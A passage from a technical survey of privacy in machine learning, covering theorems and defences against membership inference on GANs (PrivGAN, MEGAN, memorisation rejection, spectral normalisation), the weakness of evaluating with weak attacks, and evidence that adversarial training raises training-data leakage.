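The proof also assumes that the discriminator's output is bounded and changes smoothly with its parameters. The second step is the most doubtful, because it treats training errors as negligible. The full formula multiplies those errors by n, so they are negligible only if they are far smaller than 1/n, and GAN training is rarely that exact.

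Even if the assumptions hold, the guarantee is weak. For certain invertible generators, c = 2 when the discriminator's output lies between −1 and 1. With that value, δ is about 3 per cent at ε = 1 for 1,000 samples from a GAN trained on 100,000 records. A company that published 1,000 of the real records at random would satisfy a stricter guarantee, with ε = 0 and δ = 1 per cent, while completely exposing 1,000 people. The theorem therefore does not rule out copying. From about 32,000 samples, δ exceeds 1, and the guarantee at ε = 1 no longer limits what the samples can reveal. Lin and colleagues conclude that developers still need methods such as DP-SGD.

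The theorem does not cover a released model, because anyone who has the generator can draw unlimited samples, so n has no limit. They can also search the latent vectors for the one that best reproduces a candidate. If an online service does not limit sampling, n is unlimited there too.

A second theorem covers attackers who can draw unlimited samples but cannot access the parameters. It shows that an attacker's advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is at most the total variation distance between the generated and real distributions. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For GANs, Lin and colleagues show that this limit shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/4), where m is the number of training records, so halving it takes sixteen times as many records.

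This result assumes that the probability of ending up with a given generator falls exponentially with its total loss on the training records. The calibration argument of Chen and colleagues rests on nearly the same assumption, which Lin and colleagues think is unlikely to hold strictly in practice. The theorem's limit can also be far too loose. The detectors of Olagoke and colleagues told generated genomes from real ones with at least 93 per cent accuracy, which implies a distance of at least 0.86. The theorem would then allow a TPR of 87 per cent at an FPR of 1 per cent, but the best measured was 6.4 per cent.

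### Several generators that must look alike

PrivGAN, the defence that Mukherjee and colleagues propose, splits the training set at random into N parts and trains a generator and a discriminator on each. An additional network, the privacy discriminator, learns to tell which generator made a sample. Each generator has to fool both its own discriminator and this network:

total = Σ (ordinary GAN objective of pair i) + λ × Σ E[log D_p,i(G_i(z))]

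D_p,i is the probability that the privacy discriminator assigns to the correct generator, i. A generator that memorised its own part of the data would produce recognisable samples, so the second term pushes all the generators towards what the parts have in common, with a strength set by the weight λ.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained on a tenth of each dataset and tried three attacks. The first was LOGAN's ranking by discriminator score. The second measured the total variation distance between the scores of training and held-out images, which is the largest advantage any attacker could get from one image's score. The third was Hilprecht and colleagues' test on sets of images, which uses only generated samples. The table gives results, in per cent, for two pairs of networks.

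| Attack and dataset | No leak | Standard GAN | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGAN, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 72.3 | 56.8 | 42.4 | 15.4 |
| LOGAN, LFW faces | 10 | 72.4 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 8.6 |
| Score distance, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 91.0 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 24.4 |
| Score distance, LFW faces | 0 | 75.6 | 23.7 | 9.7 | 26.1 |
| Sets of images, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 62 | 61 | 56 | 52 |
| Sets of images, LFW faces | 50 | 77 | 66 | 57 | 55 |

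The protection is substantial, but on CIFAR-10 the LOGAN attack falls to near the level of guessing only at λ = 10. As λ rises, the images get worse, and some classes appear more often at the expense of others. Mukherjee and colleagues found the loss of usefulness almost negligible only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with λ at 0.1 and 1.

The results for faces at λ = 10 show how a defence can work against one attack and fail against another. LOGAN did worse than guessing, yet the distance between the two sets of scores was larger than at λ = 1. LOGAN relies on members scoring high, so it would miss members whose scores differed in some other way. Part of the distance may be due to chance, since the training set had only about 1,300 faces.

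PrivGAN has no formal guarantee, and the protection that a given λ provides depends on the dataset. Shateri and colleagues note that it is also a poor choice for small datasets because it splits the data. Mukherjee and colleagues advise against releasing the privacy discriminator because it could help an attacker.

### Changing the generator's objective

Shateri and colleagues first trained three GANs on a tenth of MNIST, using the same generator but progressively weaker discriminators. The LOGAN attack identified 60, 54 and 32 per cent of the training images respectively, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. The weakest discriminator scored training images only 0.03 higher than test images on average, so an attack can do much better than guessing even when the average scores are close.

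They therefore measure overfitting by how much the two distributions of scores overlap, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

ρ = ∫ √(p_member(s) × p_non-member(s)) ds

This measure is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap, and it is also sensitive to differences in spread. It was 0.50, 0.66 and 0.86 for the three GANs.

The first defence, the maximum-entropy GAN (MEGAN), trains the generator to produce images that leave the discriminator as uncertain as possible, with an output of one half, rather than images it classifies as real. The ideal solution is the same as for an ordinary GAN. The second, MIMGAN, adds a network trained to predict a training image from a generated one, and penalises the generator when the prediction succeeds. But it pairs each generated image with a training image chosen at random, so the generated image contains no information about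 which one was chosen. It is therefore doubtful that the penalty measures leakage, and MIMGAN may work as a more general form of regularisation.

The next table compares these defences with a privGAN that had two pairs of networks and λ = 10. Usefulness means the classifier accuracy that fell sharply for DP-GAN.

| Model | LOGAN, MNIST | Usefulness, MNIST | LOGAN, Fashion-MNIST | Usefulness, Fashion-MNIST |
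|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN | 59.2% | 96.9% | 44.5% | 81.0% |
| MEGAN | 12.1% | 94.2% | 12.2% | 77.2% |
| MIMGAN | 13.0% | 93.0% | 11.4% | 77.7% |
| PrivGAN | 12.2% | 77.5% | 13.0% | 67.1% |

MEGAN gives nearly the same protection as privGAN with much less computation and no additional network. However, Shateri and colleagues tested their defences only against attacks that use the discriminator's scores, because they considered attacks on generators hardly better than guessing. Most developers release only the generator, so they can learn little from these results about their remaining risk.

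### Rejecting samples close to the training data

*Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) proposes filtering the samples used to train the generator. Before each generator update, the method uses features from a pretrained network to find the training image nearest to each generated one. If the distance is below a threshold, it discards the sample and draws another. Training therefore doesn't push the generator to move an already realistic image still closer to a training image. The discriminator still trains on all samples.

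The defence was tested with BigGAN on CIFAR-10, using the data-copying test of Meehan and colleagues. Thresholds up to 0.13 reduced copying with little change in FID. Higher thresholds reduced copying further but made the images worse, and some copying remained at 0.16. The search for neighbours as much as doubled the training time. A BigGAN with data augmentation copied more than one without it, even though augmentation helps keep the discriminator from overfitting.

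The absolute amount of copying is uncertain because the comparison images came from CIFAR10.1, whose makers had removed near-duplicates of the training images. Even a perfect generator would occasionally produce such near-duplicates and so appear to copy. The improvement is more reliable, since it also appeared with two other test sets and other distance measures.

Bai and colleagues did not run a membership inference attack. Rejection could even give such an attack a new signal if the generator began producing unusually few images within the threshold distance of each training image. Rejection also uses the real images to update the generator, so adding it to a privately trained GAN would weaken the privacy guarantee.

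### Limiting how steeply the discriminator's score changes

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove that differentially private training limits a discriminator's overfitting. If the loss runs from 0 to 1, the generalisation gap is at most e^ε − 1. This bound is 0.11 for ε = 0.1, but it exceeds 1, the largest possible gap, when ε is above 0.69. Lin and colleagues object that one can learn little about the GAN from a small gap, because a discriminator that gives every image the same score has no gap, whatever the generator produces.

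In their experiments, Wu and colleagues limited how quickly the discriminator's score can change with the image, rather than using private training. They regard this as a related form of stability. Spectral normalisation imposes such a limit by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. Weight clipping does so by keeping every weight between −0.01 and 0.01.

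A membership inference attack that applied a single threshold to the discriminator's score had an AUC of 0.729 against a DCGAN trained on half of the LFW faces. Spectral normalisation reduced the AUC to 0.506 and weight clipping reduced it to 0.501, with no loss in Inception Score. A black-box attacker who knew the membership of 30 per cent of the images had an AUC of 0.549 against the original GAN and 0.497 with spectral normalisation. On patches of breast tissue, the original GAN leaked little (AUC 0.531), so there was little leakage to reduce.

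The protection does not carry over to every GAN, since BigGAN's discriminator memorised most of its training images despite spectral normalisation.

### Why passing a weak attack proves little

Testing a network with only one attack can miss privacy leakage, and the clearest example comes from classifiers. In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) ran seven attacks on the same CIFAR-100 networks. An attack that uses only the model's highest confidence was right 75.6 per cent of the time, and LiRA was right 80.3 per cent of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, however, the first attack had a true-positive rate of 0.08 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, while LiRA's was 25.7 per cent. A developer who had run only the first attack at a low false-positive rate would have declared these networks safe.

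Li and colleagues also compared the attacks with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores. The older attacks, which ignore how difficult an image is, were least likely to identify the most memorised images, while attacks that calibrate for each image identified them most often.

Across types of data augmentation on CIFAR-10, the correlation between measured leakage and the accuracy gap was 0.71 with the weaker attack and 0.22 with LiRA. Label smoothing, which trains the classifier on labels slightly below 100 per cent certainty, raised test accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 70.3 to 72.2 per cent, but also raised LiRA's TPR from 34.2 to 39.2 per cent. Aerni and colleagues found that earlier evaluations of five classifier defences had understated leakage about tenfold.

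None of the GAN defences above was tested against an attack calibrated for each image, and none of the evaluations reports a TPR at a low FPR. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues have shown that LiRA works with a GAN's discriminator, so a stronger test is available. Until someone runs it, attack results close to random guessing show only that the defences stop the attacks their designers chose.

### Robust classifiers leak more

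A defence against one kind of attack can make another kind easier. An adversarial example is an input with a tiny, deliberate change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. The usual defence, adversarial training, searches at every step for the most harmful small change to each training image and trains on the altered image. The classifier learns to give the same answer throughout a small region around each original image.

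*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* shows why defending a classifier against adversarial examples exposes its training data. Training can make the classifier give the same answer for slightly altered images, but only around the training images. Each training image therefore shapes the classifier's behaviour across a whole region and has more influence on it. New images do not get the same protection, so an attacker can test whether an image was in the training set by altering it and checking whether the classifier remains confident.

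The table compares ordinary training with the most common form of adversarial training, which uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to find the harmful changes. All figures are percentages, and guessing would be right half the time.

| Dataset and training | Test accuracy | Altered training images, accuracy | Altered test images, accuracy | Attack using original images | Attack using altered images |
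|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.0 | 0 | 0 | 57.4 | 50.9 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 87.3 | 96.1 | 46.6 | 74.9 | 75.7 |
| Yale faces, ordinary | 98.3 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 55.9 | 54.3 |
| Yale faces, PGD | 96.7 | 99.0 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 68.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacker's advantage rose from 15 to 51 percentage points. On the faces, PGD training barely changed ordinary test accuracy, but it opened a 21-point gap between accuracy on altered training images and on altered test images, which the attack using altered images exploited. All six defences in the study increased leakage, raising the attacker's advantage by up to 4.5 times.

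Li and colleagues criticise the methods used in these attacks as weak, so they repeated the comparison with LiRA. TRADES trains on the original images and penalises any change in output when those images are altered. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also makes small harmful changes to the network's weights, which acts as regularisation.

| Training | CIFAR-10, test accuracy | CIFAR-10, TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100, test accuracy | CIFAR-100, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
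|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8% | 8.2% | 70.3% | 34.2% |
| PGD | 82.2% | 23.8% | 51.3% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 80.0% | 17.9% | 49.0% | 60.2% |
| PGD with AWP | 82.6% | 10.6% | 54.4% | 39.9% |
| TRADES with AWP | 80.5% | 12.4% | 51.3% | 57.5% |

The main finding holds under the stronger attack. Li and colleagues also computed Feldman's memorisation score for 5,000 CIFAR-100 images. The scores were generally higher after PGD training, which further supports the explanation.

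How much adversarial training increases leakage depends on the method. With AWP, PGD training leaked little more than ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and the difference was within the variation between networks. Li and colleagues conclude that, among adversarially trained classifiers, the more robust ones do not necessarily leak more. AWP also lowered accuracy on the training images, from 99 to 93 per cent on CIFAR-10, which suggests that much of the additional leakage comes from overfitting. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) gives the same explanation and combines adversarial training with differential privacy. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) finds a conflict between robustness and privacy across current robust training methods, but leaves open whether it is unavoidable.

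Robustness and privacy also conflict in model inversion. Torp and colleagues argue that recent inversion defences work because they make classifiers rely on features that tiny changes to an image can disrupt. Such a classifier reveals less about what a person looks like, but is easier to fool. Their training method, AT-AT, lets a developer choose how much of one protection to give up for the other.
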